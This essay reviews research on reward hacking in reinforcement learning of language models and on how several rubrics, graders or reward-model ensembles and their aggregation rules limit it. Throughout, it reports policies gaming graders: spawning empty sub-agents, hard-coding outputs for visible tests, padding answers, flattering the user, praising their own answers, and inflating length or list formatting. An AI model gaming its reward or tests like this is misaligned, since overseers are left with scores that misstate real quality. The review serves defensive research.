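| Synthetic visual puzzles | Feedback from a judge, Kimi K2 |
| General-purpose tasks | Generative reward models |

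Several of the programs in this table give partial credit, so fine-grained rewards don't require a language model. For example, if a picture contains 20 birds, an answer of 19 can earn more than an answer of 12.

K2's rubric reward was for open-ended generation. Kimi Team extended the approach to coding agents, search agents and agents that produce artifacts, as well as chat assistants. (An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser.) They describe the GRMs as fine-grained evaluators, in contrast to binary judges, and name six qualities as examples of what they assess:

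- helpfulness
- response readiness
- contextual relevance
- an appropriate level of detail
- the aesthetic quality of generated artifacts
- strict instruction following

They don't define these further, and "response readiness" could mean several things. Some of the qualities can conflict. If a user asks for a plain page with one table, an elaborate design may look better but follow the instruction less well. A single rubric would have to weigh the qualities the same way for every task, whereas separate rubrics could give appearance more weight for web pages than for database code.

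Kimi Team present several rubrics as a guard against reward hacking and overfitting. They describe them as "multiple alternative GRM rubrics tailored to different task contexts", which could mean either a separate rubric for each kind of task or several rubrics for the same answer. Only the latter is a rubric ensemble.

In these environments the GRMs work "on top of verified reward signals". A test suite might check whether a coding agent's program runs correctly while a GRM grades how well the agent followed the user's instructions. The relative weight of the two signals can determine which program gets the higher reward. Suppose a program earns 1 for passing the tests, plus a GRM grade between 0 and 1. A correct program with a grade of 0.1 gets 1.1, and a broken one with a grade of 0.9 gets 0.9. If the grade counts double, the rewards are 1.2 and 1.8, and training favours the broken program.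 Kimi Team do not state the weights, or whether a failed test cancels the grade.

Their training objective also includes a penalty on changes to the policy. For each token, the word or word fragment that a model produces in one step, the penalty is

τ · (log(new probability / old probability))²

The constant τ sets the strength of the penalty. The old probability comes from the previous policy, which generated the answers, so the penalty limits how far each update can move the policy. Unlike the KL penalty in the usual set-up, it does not keep the policy close to its starting model. Many small updates in the same direction can still add up to a large change that exploits a grader's weaknesses, so preventing reward hacking depends more on the graders.

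### Two reward problems that Kimi Team describe in detail

Kimi Team are more specific about reward hacking in another part of the training. K2.5 can act as an orchestrator, which splits a task among several sub-agents that work at the same time. Left to itself, the orchestrator tended to fall back on doing everything with a single agent, so the team rewarded it for creating sub-agents. That opened a loophole, because the orchestrator could create many sub-agents without dividing the task in any useful way. They therefore used three terms:

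reward = λ₁ · (creating sub-agents) + λ₂ · (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the overall result)

The second term makes creating empty sub-agents less rewarding. An orchestrator could presumably exploit this too, by handing out trivial subtasks that are sure to finish. But the team gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so by the end the reward depended only on the overall result.

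The other problem resembles overfitting to one preference signal. Moonshot had previously rewarded models for solving problems within a fixed length budget. These models learned to reason briefly, but often couldn't use a larger budget on harder problems. A training method called Toggle switches between two rewards after a fixed number of updates. In one phase, a correct answer earns its reward only if it stays within the budget, except on problems the model still often gets wrong. In the other phase, answers can be any length up to the model's maximum. The budget for each problem is based on the lengths of the model's correct answers at the start of training.

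Toggle shortened the outputs of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier reasoning model, by 25% to 30% on average, with a negligible effect on performance. This is some evidence that switching between rewards can keep a policy from adapting too closely to one of them. But both rewards used the same measure of correctness and differed only in how they treated length, so the result is weak evidence about switching between rubrics that disagree about quality.

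### What Kimi Team leave undisclosed

Kimi Team give no comparable detail about the rubrics. They don't say how many there are, quote them or explain how their scores are combined into one reward. They also don't identify the model behind the GRMs or describe how they trained it. An appendix on the training software mentions a judge module for "multi-faceted reward signals" but gives no rule for combining them.

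Neither the main text nor the appendices compare training on several rubrics with training on one, though the team did publish evidence for other decisions. For example, they compared three schedules for mixing images into pretraining, and they measured text benchmarks before and after reinforcement learning on visual tasks. The score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, rose from 84.7 to 86.4 after the visual training.

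The finished model's benchmark results don't show how much reward hacking the rubrics prevented. K2.5 scored 75.6% on AdvancedIF, a benchmark of instruction following, compared with 81.1% for GPT-5.2 and 63.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. But its score depends on the pretraining data, the fine-tuning and every other reward as well as on the GRMs. K2.5 does show that a developer thought several rubrics were worth using in a large training run.

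### Kimi K3 adds hidden checks

Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, is larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters. The abstract of its technical report, *Kimi K3* (July 2026), describes reinforcement learning across general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Moonshot trained nine expert models, one for each combination of three task areas and three levels of effort, and then combined them into one.

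The final model combines the experts by training on its own answers, with an expert for that kind of task scoring every token. The reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the expert's probability for the token and the final model's, with extreme values cut off. If the expert gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the final model gives it 0.3, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. If the expert gives it 0.1 and the final model 0.4, the reward is about −1.39. The final model learns to write as the expert would, so it may also learn the expert's flaws, including any that came from exploiting the expert's own grader.

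K3 also trained on long tasks in which it received a goal, the constraints and a way to check its work, but no example solution. Neurohive reports that the reward depended on the final state of the environment, not on the agent's claim to have finished.

Moonshot used two verifiers for these tasks. A public one gives the agent feedback while it works, and a hidden one tests the result in situations the agent has not seen. An agent might satisfy the public verifier by hard-coding the expected outputs for the public verifier's test cases, but the hidden cases would expose this. The hidden verifier offers less protection over a whole training run, because if its verdict feeds into the reward, the policy can still learn its gaps by trial and error without ever seeing the tests.

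This defence relies on tasks whose results a verifier can check. The review doesn't cover how Moonshot graded K3's open-ended answers, so it is unclear whether Moonshot still used several rubrics, as it did for K2.5.

### Rubric-based graders at other developers

DeepSeek, another Chinese company, has published work on a similar grader. This judge, by Liu and colleagues, writes its own principles for every case, whereas Moonshot wrote K2's core and prescriptive rubrics in advance. Fixed rubrics are easier for developers to inspect, but they stay the same while the policy learns to exploit their weaknesses. The DeepSeek research paper does not document how the company trained a released model.

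Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), from an Alibaba team that builds applications on the company's Qwen models, use pairwise comparisons, as K2 did. In *Open Rubric System*, they adapt the rubrics to each comparison. They argue that scalar reward models are brittle and easy to hack in open-ended tasks because they compress many kinds of preference into one opaque score.

Huawei focuses on whether the judge applies a rubric correctly. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that medium-sized language models struggle with complicated instructions and output with many fields, so the team trained its GRM before using it to train a policy.

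For the training data, several frontier models independently scored each sample answer against the rubric, and the team kept the median score for each criterion. For example, if three models give 1, 1 and 0 for "names the correct diagnosis", the median is 1. For criteria about something checkable, such as a number, the team also kept the value that one of the models had extracted from the answer.

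The GRM then received a format reward and a content reward. The format reward was 1 if the output had all the required fields in the right form, and 0 otherwise. The content reward was an average over the criteria. For checkable criteria, it depended on whether the GRM had extracted the right value, and for the others, on whether the GRM's score agreed with the median.

The team did not supervise the GRM's written reasoning, so the GRM could reach the right score for a poor reason. Even so, the team trained it on each criterion separately, and the median removes an occasional mistake by one of the frontier models. But the median keeps any preference that most of those models share, and the GRM learns it as if it were part of the rubric.

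## What "several rubrics" can mean, and how scores are combined

Kimi Team's wording doesn't make clear whether several rubrics ever grade the same answer. People might describe at least five arrangements as using several graders, and they protect against different errors. How much they help also depends on the aggregation rule, the formula that turns several scores into one reward.

### Five arrangements

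| Arrangement | Errors it could cancel | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Many criteria in one rubric | Random slips in single verdicts | Gaps in the rubric, and biases that affect most of the judge's verdicts |
| A different rubric for each kind of task | None on any given prompt, though the criteria fit the task better | Every error of that task's rubric and of the judge |
| Alternative rubrics for the same prompt | Gaps, odd weights and narrow tastes in one rubric | Gaps that all the rubrics share, and the judge's biases |
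| One rubric applied by several judges | Misreadings and tastes of one judge | Gaps in the rubric, and biases that the judges share |
| Several separately trained reward models | Accidents of one model's training | Errors in the labels or pretraining that the models share |

Many criteria reduce the effect of a single slip, much as many questions do in an exam. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) gives a formula for this. If the judge's errors on different criteria are independent and equally large, then

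variance of the reward's error = (variance of one verdict's error) / M

M = (w₁ + … + wₖ)² / (w₁² + … + wₖ²)

M, the effective number of criteria, is about 2.5 for the meningitis rubric, which has weights of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.3. But the same judge scores the answer on every criterion, so a bias such as favouring a confident tone will probably affect most of its verdicts.

Choosing a rubric by task makes the criteria fit the task better, but the policy still has only one rubric to exploit on each prompt. It can usually infer the type of task from the prompt, so it can learn one trick for code and another for poems. The only protection is that a trick rewarded by just one rubric brings no gain on tasks scored with the others.

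Using alternative rubrics for the same prompt provides a second check on a response. Shan and Shao write the reward as an average over rubrics that could suit the prompt, and describe reward hacking as overfitting to one of them. If one medical rubric ignores length and another penalises unrequested advice, padding a response with such advice raises its average score less than its score under the first rubric alone. But rubrics that one model writes from the same instructions may well have the same gaps.

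Merging rubrics, unlike using them side by side, leaves a single rubric for scoring the policy. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, several models each write a checklist for a question, and a model merges these, keeping only items that most of the checklists support. This removes odd criteria that only one model wrote, but also useful ones.

Using several judges addresses errors in applying a rubric. *Judging the Judges* trained the same four-billion-parameter model under five judges with identical rubrics. The resulting models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical questions with expert-written criteria, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model. The gap between the best and worst trained models (0.043) was therefore about as large as the worst one's gain from training (0.039).

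How much separately trained reward models differ depends on how much their training differs. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared groups of reward models pretrained from different random seeds with groups that shared a pretraining seed and differed only in the later training on preferences. The separately pretrained models were more diverse, but training them took much more compute.

### Four aggregation rules

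Let R₁ to Rₘ be an answer's scores on m rubrics, and w₁ to wₘ the rubrics' weights.

- **Weighted mean:** R = (w₁R₁ + … + wₘRₘ) / (w₁ + … + wₘ)
- **Minimum:** R = min(R₁, …, Rₘ)
- **Veto:** R = v × (weighted mean), where v is 1 if the answer meets a mandatory criterion and 0 if it doesn't
- **Random choice:** R = Rⱼ, with a new random choice of rubric j at each training step

Suppose a sound answer scores 0.7 on each of three rubrics. A padded answer scores 1.0 for completeness, 0.9 for presentation and 0.3 for concision, and also fails a mandatory criterion against burying the main advice.

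| Rule | Sound answer | Padded answer | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean with equal weights | 0.700 | 0.733 | Padded |
| Minimum | 0.700 | 0.300 | Sound |
| Veto | 0.700 | 0 | Sound |
| Random choice, averaged over many steps | 0.700 | 0.733 | Padded |

### How a mean lets points compensate

Under the mean, the padded answer's surplus on two rubrics makes up for its failure on the third. Changing the weights changes how much surplus is needed, but a surplus can still offset the failure. If the first two rubrics weigh 1 each, the third must weigh more than 1.25 for the sound answer to score higher. If the policy then raises the padded answer's presentation score from 0.9 to 1.0, that threshold rises to 1.5.

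The same thing happens among the criteria of one rubric. Gunjal and colleagues told their rubric writer to label a criterion essential if its "omission invalidates the response". But the meningitis answer that overlooked the emergency scored 0.57 under the weighted mean.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested how much of the damage comes from aggregation. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model on medical prompts, keeping the wording of the criteria fixed and changing only how the verdicts were combined. They scored the model on coverage, using detailed criteria like those in training, and on appropriateness, using held-out criteria written by physicians.

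| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Groups in which every criterion must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Changing how the scores were combined recovered between a third and two fifths of the lost appropriateness, while reweighting the criteria recovered none. In science, where the criteria require real derivations, the two alternatives recovered at most 3.2 points.

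The grouped rule multiplies the verdicts within each group, so one failure cancels that group's credit:

R = (W₁ × product of verdicts in group 1 + … + Wₖ × product of verdicts in group k) / (W₁ + … + Wₖ)

Each W is the total weight of a group's criteria. If a policy always meets one of a group's three criteria and meets each of the other two half the time, independently, it earns only a quarter of the group's weight on average. Meeting an easy criterion therefore earns much less when the policy often fails the others in its group, but a high score in one group can still make up for a low score in another.

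*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) keeps partial credit but accounts for dependencies between criteria. For example, an explanation of why a treatment suits the diagnosis should earn little if the diagnosis is wrong. The method builds a graph of these dependencies for each prompt and adjusts the scores before adding them up.

### Equal weights and unequal influence

How much a criterion counts depends on its gain as well as its weight. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's gain as the judge's average score for answers that meet it minus the average for answers that don't. A criterion's influence is its weight times its gain. If two criteria have equal weights but gains of 20 and 5, meeting the first counts four times as much as meeting the second.

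Rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gain made the rankings worse when Fan and colleagues tried it using the true labels, which a developer would not normally have. On one dataset, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Part of the reason is that a small gain often means the judge can hardly tell whether an answer meets the criterion, so scaling up the scores also magnifies the noise. Their own rule instead clips each score to a range set by the typical low and high scores in the current group, which limits how much one extreme score can affect the result.

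Averaging over judges can also give a worse result than using the better judge alone. In *Judging the Judges*, training with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the only judge gave a HealthBench score of 0.296, and training with only DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 0.338. Training on the plain mean of the two judges gave 0.307. *Judging the Judges* then replaced an answer's reward with the group mean, which makes its advantage zero, if the two ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale. This affected about 5% of answers and raised the score to 0.347.

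They also tried giving more weight to confident judges. For ratings from 1 to 5, a judge's weight was 1/(1 + variance), where the variance measures how widely the judge spreads its probability over the ratings. If one judge puts all its probability on 4 and another splits it evenly between 2 and 4, their weights are 1 and 0.5, and the combined rating is 3.67 instead of 3.5. The best policy, trained with both changes, scored 0.364. However, GPT-4o-mini was one of its two training judges and also graded the benchmark, which may have raised the score.

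Dropping disputed answers means that training neither rewards nor penalises them. If two judges gave the padded answer 1.0 and 0.3, it would be dropped, so the policy would not learn to avoid padding.

### The minimum and its weaknesses

If the scores are combined by taking the minimum, a high score cannot make up for a low one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) applied this method to several reward models that estimate the same quality. As long as one model does not overrate an answer, the policy gains nothing by inflating the other scores. With the mean, a single inflated score raises the result.

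This reasoning is weaker for rubrics that measure different things, since a low score may be due to a strict rubric rather than a bad answer. If one rubric never gives more than 0.4 and the others rarely give less, the minimum nearly always equals the strict rubric's score, so the policy is effectively optimising against a single rubric.

Noise causes a similar problem. Suppose one rubric's score for the sound answer is equally likely to be 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low. The minimum is then 0.7 or 0.5, so only errors that lower the score affect the result. Putting all rubrics on a common scale can correct for harshness but not for noise.

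Some rules are less extreme. One takes the mean of the scores and subtracts their variance multiplied by a constant λ. The padded answer's scores have a variance of about 0.096, so the sound answer wins once λ exceeds 0.35. *Helping or Herding?* also tested the median, which limits the effect of a single extreme score. In the worked example, the median would give the padded answer 0.9, because the only rubric that penalises padding is the outlier.

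### Vetoes

With a veto, high scores elsewhere cannot make up for failing a chosen criterion, but the remaining criteria can still compensate for one another. In *CARE*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) add a mandatory criterion when they catch the policy exploiting a rubric. In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, the rubric required only "a script", and the policy returned Python code. The new criterion required a broadcast script, and any answer that failed it got a reward of zero. When they averaged such criteria with the rest instead, the policy's score on the instruction-following benchmark InfoBench fell from 82.9 to 80.8, and its other benchmark scores fell too.

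*V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, uses a broader veto. If the judge confirms that an answer contains a listed pitfall, the answer loses both its rubric points and its credit for a correct final result.

The drawback is a sparse training signal. If one answer in ten meets the mandatory criterion, a group of eight contains no such answer 43% of the time. Every reward in that group is zero, and so is every advantage. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that when an answer had to meet every criterion to earn any reward, all answers received the same reward in about two thirds of the groups.

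Li and colleagues also warn that a veto makes a badly specified criterion more harmful. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* checks for such criteria by having the model that writes a rubric confirm that the reference answer meets every essential criterion. Any failure counts as an error in the rubric.

### Rubric Anchors

*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) combines a veto with other non-linear rules. The team, at the Chinese technology company Ant Group, collected more than 10,000 rubrics, some for a whole dataset, some for a kind of task and some for a single prompt. They found that relying on one rubric makes exploitation more likely, but that adding rubrics indiscriminately brings only marginal gains.

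Each rubric has several dimensions with their own scores and weights. A weighted sum is the baseline, which the team modifies in four ways:

- **Veto:** failing a critical dimension cancels the reward from all the others.
- **Saturation:** beyond a threshold, further gains on one dimension count for less.
- **Interaction:** the value of one criterion can depend on another.
- **Shaping:** a non-linear function widens the gaps between high scores.

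The team describes these rules in words, without formulas, but the worked example shows how they could favour different answers. If a simple form of saturation caps every score at 0.8, the padded answer averages 0.633 and the sound one wins with 0.7. If a simple form of shaping squares every score, the padded answer again averages 0.633, but the sound one drops to 0.49, so the padded answer wins by more than it did on the original scores.

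The veto relies on a defence rubric that the team wrote after the policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria in early runs. To write it, the team examined answers with unusually high rewards and sorted the recurring tricks. They used the rubric in all later stages. It targets the same two tricks as Moonshot's prescriptive rubrics.

A language model checks whether the first sentence of an answer compliments the user's question. It then looks for remarks anywhere in the answer that praise the answer itself, such as a note calling the response well structured. An answer with either fault scores zero, whatever its other merits. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues report that this prevented sudden jumps in reward and allowed longer training, but they give no measured comparison. The check for compliments is narrow, since a compliment in the second sentence would pass.

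The finished model, Rubicon-preview, averaged 70.5 on seven benchmarks, compared with 65.3 for its base model. Most of the benchmarks test writing, emotional intelligence or instruction following. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tested the model independently and found gains on several open-ended benchmarks but losses on two tests of instruction following. Neither result isolates the effect of the aggregation rules, because the training data and rubrics also affected the scores.

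Rubrics for different tasks also interfered with one another. Training only on creativity and empathy rubrics lowered scores on two instruction-following benchmarks by about six points each. Training only on instruction-following rubrics lowered the score on a test of emotional intelligence by 2.2 points. The team therefore trained in stages, starting with instruction following.

### Random choice and normalisation

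Choosing a criterion at random predates rubric-based training. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic researchers had a language model pick the less harmful of two answers, using one of 16 written principles chosen at random for each comparison. They found that a preference model trained on these labels was notably more robust than one trained with a single principle. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) suggests that averaging over all the principles might produce better data but would need a lot of computation.

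With rubrics, too, choosing one at random approximates the mean score with less computation. Because the choice is unpredictable, the policy does best by maximising its average score across the rubrics, and the padded answer still wins. Rotation adds randomness to the reward without changing which answers it favours on average. All answers in a group also need to be scored with the same rubric, or an answer could win merely because its rubric was more lenient.

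Dividing by the group's standard deviation σ can change what training optimises. In a group of two, the better answer always gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however small the gap, so rotation becomes a majority vote across the rubrics. The padded answer gets +1, +1 and −1 on the three rubrics, an average of +0.33. If it instead scored 1.0, 0.65 and 0.65, its mean of 0.767 would still beat the sound answer's 0.7, but it would lose on two of the three rubrics. Its average advantage would then be −0.33, and training would favour the sound answer.

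For larger groups, the average advantage of answer i over m equally likely rubrics is

[(Rᵢ₁ − μ₁)/σ₁ + … + (Rᵢₘ − μₘ)/σₘ] / m

Each rubric's score differences are weighted in inverse proportion to the spread of its scores, so a rubric that barely separates the answers gains influence, and its noise is amplified too. *GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately before adding them, which produces a similar reweighting without choosing rubrics at random. Kimi Team subtract only the mean, so rotating rubrics in their set-up would leave the average target unchanged.

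*Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to use one part of a rubric at a time, which is that averaging narrows the differences between answers' rewards. Lan, Xiong and colleagues measured a within-group reward variance of 0.10 for the overall mean, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for separate classes of criteria such as accuracy and completeness. But they also divide by the standard deviation, σ, which undoes any uniform shrinkage, so the narrower spread matters only if the noise has not shrunk in proportion. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) varies the reward by leaving out single criteria at random.

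### The cost of more judging

A judge that checks each criterion separately needs one request per criterion for each answer, and using several judges multiplies that number by the number of judges. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small training run with 50 steps, 32 prompts per step, eight answers per prompt and about 7.4 criteria per rubric. That comes to roughly 95,000 verdicts, and the judging cost about $12. Large training runs need far more answers, and agents produce much longer ones.

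Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of requests by selecting criteria in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. They use a model from exam design that gives every criterion a difficulty and a measure of how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. The method assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality, so it suits a single coherent rubric better than several rubrics deliberately designed to reward different qualities.

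Three rubrics of equal length applied by two judges need six times as many verdicts as one rubric and one judge. Choosing one rubric and one judge at random for each step adds no verdicts, but it rules out taking the minimum score or checking for disagreement, since both require several scores for the same answer.

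## Why several graders should be harder to fool, and when they are not

Developers use several graders in the hope that if one makes a mistake, the others will correct it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, traces this hope to the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in 1785 that if voters are right more often than not and err independently, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. Training complicates this because the policy searches for answers that the graders get wrong.

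### The argument in four premises

| Premise | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Every grader errs. | A grader whose scores keep tracking a stronger reference evaluation, however long a policy trains on them. One grader would then be enough. |
| Different graders err differently. | Graders whose errors on the same answers are almost perfectly correlated. |
| Answers that exploit all the graders are harder to find than good answers. | Training runs in which every grader's score rises while the reference evaluation falls. |
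| The aggregation rule passes this protection on to the policy. | A policy that exploits one grader's error through the combined reward, although the other graders scored the answer correctly. |

Every grader almost certainly errs, but only some errors do harm. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), maximising a reward can lead to hacking when a bad answer scores above the best one. A bad answer with a middling score can also slow training, because the policy may stall near that answer if it scores above the policy's current average.

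Suppose the true quality of a bad answer is 0.3. Three graders score it correctly and a fourth gives it 1.0, so its mean score is 0.475. All four give the best available answer 0.8. The faulty grader alone would have led the policy to the bad answer, and using the mean prevents that. But if the policy's answers currently average 0.4, training will still reinforce the bad answer until that average rises above 0.475.

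### How much averaging removes

Let m graders score the same answer. Each makes an error with mean zero and variance s², and the errors of any two graders have correlation r, so their covariance is rs². The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. With m graders there are m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

variance of the summed error = ms² + m(m − 1)rs²

The mean is the sum divided by m, which divides the variance by m²:

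variance of the mean error = s²(r + (1 − r)/m)

Adding graders shrinks (1 − r)/m but does not change r. With r = 0.5, the variance with four graders is 0.5 + 0.125, or 62.5%, of a single grader's, and adding more graders cannot bring it below 50%.

| Correlation r | 2 graders | 4 graders | 9 graders | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 11% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 63% | 44% | 33% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 62.5% | 56% | 50% |
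| 0.75 | 88% | 81% | 78% | 75% |

Another way to express this is the effective number of graders, which is how many independent graders would give the same variance:

effective number = m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Four graders with r = 0.5 are worth 1.6 independent ones, and even a hundred would be worth slightly less than two.

### Why optimisation finds the shared errors

Each grader's error can be split into a part that all the graders share and a part of its own. If the correlation between graders' errors is r = 0.5, the two parts contribute equally to the variance of a single grader's error. Averaging four graders reduces the variance to 0.625 of a single grader's, and the shared part accounts for 0.5 of that 0.625, or 80%. Most of the error that a policy could still exploit is therefore shared by all four graders.

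Training strengthens this effect. Suppose a policy could learn either of two exploits. The first raises one grader's score by 0.4, and the second raises all four graders' scores by 0.4. If the grader fooled by both were used alone, each exploit would raise the reward by 0.4. With the mean of four graders, the first raises the reward by 0.1 and the second by 0.4, so training reinforces the second four times as strongly. Taking the minimum removes the first exploit's gain but not the second's. Any rule that rewards a genuine improvement seen by all four graders will also reward the second exploit, because both produce the same scores.

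An exploit also has to work often enough for the policy to learn it. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) tested this with a transformer of about 100,000 parameters, holding the rate of wrongly accepted answers fixed and varying how many prompts shared the same wrong answer. What the policy learned on other prompts tended to suppress an isolated exploit, but this effect weakened as more prompts shared the exploit and disappeared at the highest level of sharing. The experiment had only one grader, but it suggests that an exploit that works on many prompts, such as writing longer answers, is more dangerous than one that works on a single prompt.

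Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show how steeply the damage from a grading error grows with its size. The policy that best trades reward against a KL penalty of strength λ multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/λ), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. If λ is 0.1 and a single grader overrates an answer by 0.3, the error multiplies that answer's probability by e³, or about 20, before rescaling. If only one of four graders makes the error, the mean score is too high by 0.075 and the factor falls to about 2.1. If all four make it, the factor is about 20 again.

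They also prove a limit for large ensembles. Suppose the reward models are independent draws from a population, such as repeated training runs. As their number n grows, the true quality of a policy optimised for their mean reward approaches that of a policy optimised for the population's average reward, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In the limit, the hacking disappears if the population is right on average, but if its members share a bias, the policy converges on exploiting it.

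The theorem gives little guidance on how many graders are enough. For rewards between 0 and 1, the constant in the bound could be as large as exp(2/λ)/λ, which is about five billion when λ is 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not run experiments with ensembles.

### What a finite search can exploit

Afrin and Shihab (August 2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analysed a simpler kind of optimisation, best-of-n sampling, which keeps the one of K answers with the highest mean score from the judges. They assume that the judges score on a common scale and that each score is the sum of true quality, an offset that is the same for every answer to the prompt, and an error that varies between answers. The errors average zero, and large ones are no more common than under a normal distribution.

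If v is the variance of the mean error (strictly, an upper limit on its spread), two bounds follow:

expected overstatement of the chosen answer ≤ average offset + √(2v log K)

expected quality lost ≤ 2√(2v log K)

The quality lost is the gap in quality between the best of the K answers and the one chosen. A worse answer can be chosen only if its error exceeds the best answer's error by at least that gap. The proof therefore needs only a limit on how far apart K random errors are likely to be. The offset does not appear in the second bound because it raises every answer's score equally.

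If each judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 and no offset, and K = 16, the bound on overstatement is 0.24 for one judge, 0.19 for four judges with r = 0.5, and 0.12 for four independent judges. Searching over more answers raises the bound. With four judges, it reaches 0.24 at about 84 answers if r = 0.5, but only at 65,536 if the judges are independent.

The analysis also explains why agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right. Disagreement, measured as the average squared distance of the judges' scores from their mean, has an expected value of

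s²(1 − r)(m − 1)/m

For four judges with r = 0.5, this is 0.375s². Adding the 0.625s² that remains in the mean gives the full variance s². Disagreement measures only the part of the error that averaging removes. If every judge adds 0.2 to answers with a confident tone, their scores are exactly the same as if confident answers really were better by 0.2, so no analysis of the scores alone can detect the error.

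Detecting an error that the judges share takes an outside measure of quality, and that measure has errors too. If Afrin and Shihab compare four judges with a stronger one, any noise in the stronger judge's score enters all four measured errors and looks like a shared error. Two outside measures with independent errors would solve this, but such measures are hard to find. When the researchers tried reference models from two different families, the two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

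Their simulations stayed within the bounds in all 120 settings, but this was expected because the simulated errors were normal by construction. The tests with trained reward models are more informative. Two small language models wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and a panel of four reward models from three families was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, though noise in the reference model may have made this number too low. Using the panel instead of a single member reduced the overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for one answer-writing model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other, in standardised units. The loss in quality fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45.

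On school maths problems with an answer key, a panel of five graders chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than its members did on average. Taking the plain mean of the graders' scores led to a correct choice on 10% of prompts, and none of five other ways of combining the scores, including taking the minimum, did detectably better or worse. The model that wrote the answers was so weak that only 41% of prompts had any correct answer among the 32 candidates, which left little room for differences.

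The bounds do not fully cover reinforcement learning. They still hold if each new answer depends on earlier scores, provided that the errors keep averaging zero and their spread stays within the same limit. Once a policy has learned to produce overrated answers, the errors no longer average zero. A training pilot with three runs was too small to be conclusive.

### Ensembles that differ by random seed

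Researchers first tested the idea on language models with ensembles of trained scalar reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* followed the set-up of Gao and colleagues, training five smaller reward models on labels from a gold model with seven billion parameters. The five models differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the training data and the starting values of the final scoring layer. In half of the experiments, the researchers also reversed 25% of the labels, roughly the rate at which human labellers disagree.

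They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum ("worst-case optimisation") or the mean minus a variance penalty ("uncertainty-weighted optimisation"). For best-of-n sampling, they drew up to 12,500 answers per prompt. The ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy labels. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation with either type of label, but the mean did with noisy labels.

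Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, using the lowest score across the reward models or penalising the variance between their scores reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it without notably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which considerably limited the policy's performance.

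The researchers also tracked how much the five members disagreed during training. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised the mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. This suggests that the policy optimising the mean was moving towards answers that some members overrated, which is the aggregation failure described in the fourth row of the premises table. Ensembles of four and five members performed similarly, as expected if the members' errors are correlated.

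The design favours ensembles in one respect. The gold model both produced the labels and judged the outcome, so any bad preference it had counted as correct. The test could therefore reveal only the errors that the smaller models made in learning the labels, and some of those errors differ between seeds.

*Helping or Herding?*, by researchers at Google, used preferences from human labellers for two of its three tasks. They pretrained five language models from different seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times on the preference data, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The reward models' accuracies on held-out comparisons were nearly identical, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time.

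When the largest reward models chose among several summaries, the average single model's choice beat a summary from the unoptimised policy 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of five models reached 87.3% when the models had different fine-tuning seeds and 90% when they had different pretraining seeds. In reinforcement learning, the reference score fell most often with single reward models and least often with separately pretrained ensembles. Pretraining seeds probably matter more because fine-tuning changes a model only slightly, so models from the same pretraining run share many errors.

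Some exploits fooled every member even when the pretraining seeds differed:

- In the assistant task, the share of answers in list form rose to about 50% for the ensemble, compared with roughly 8% in the human preference data.
- In one summarisation task, the summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest string of characters copied in order from the source.
- In a task that rewarded factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made them harder to fault.

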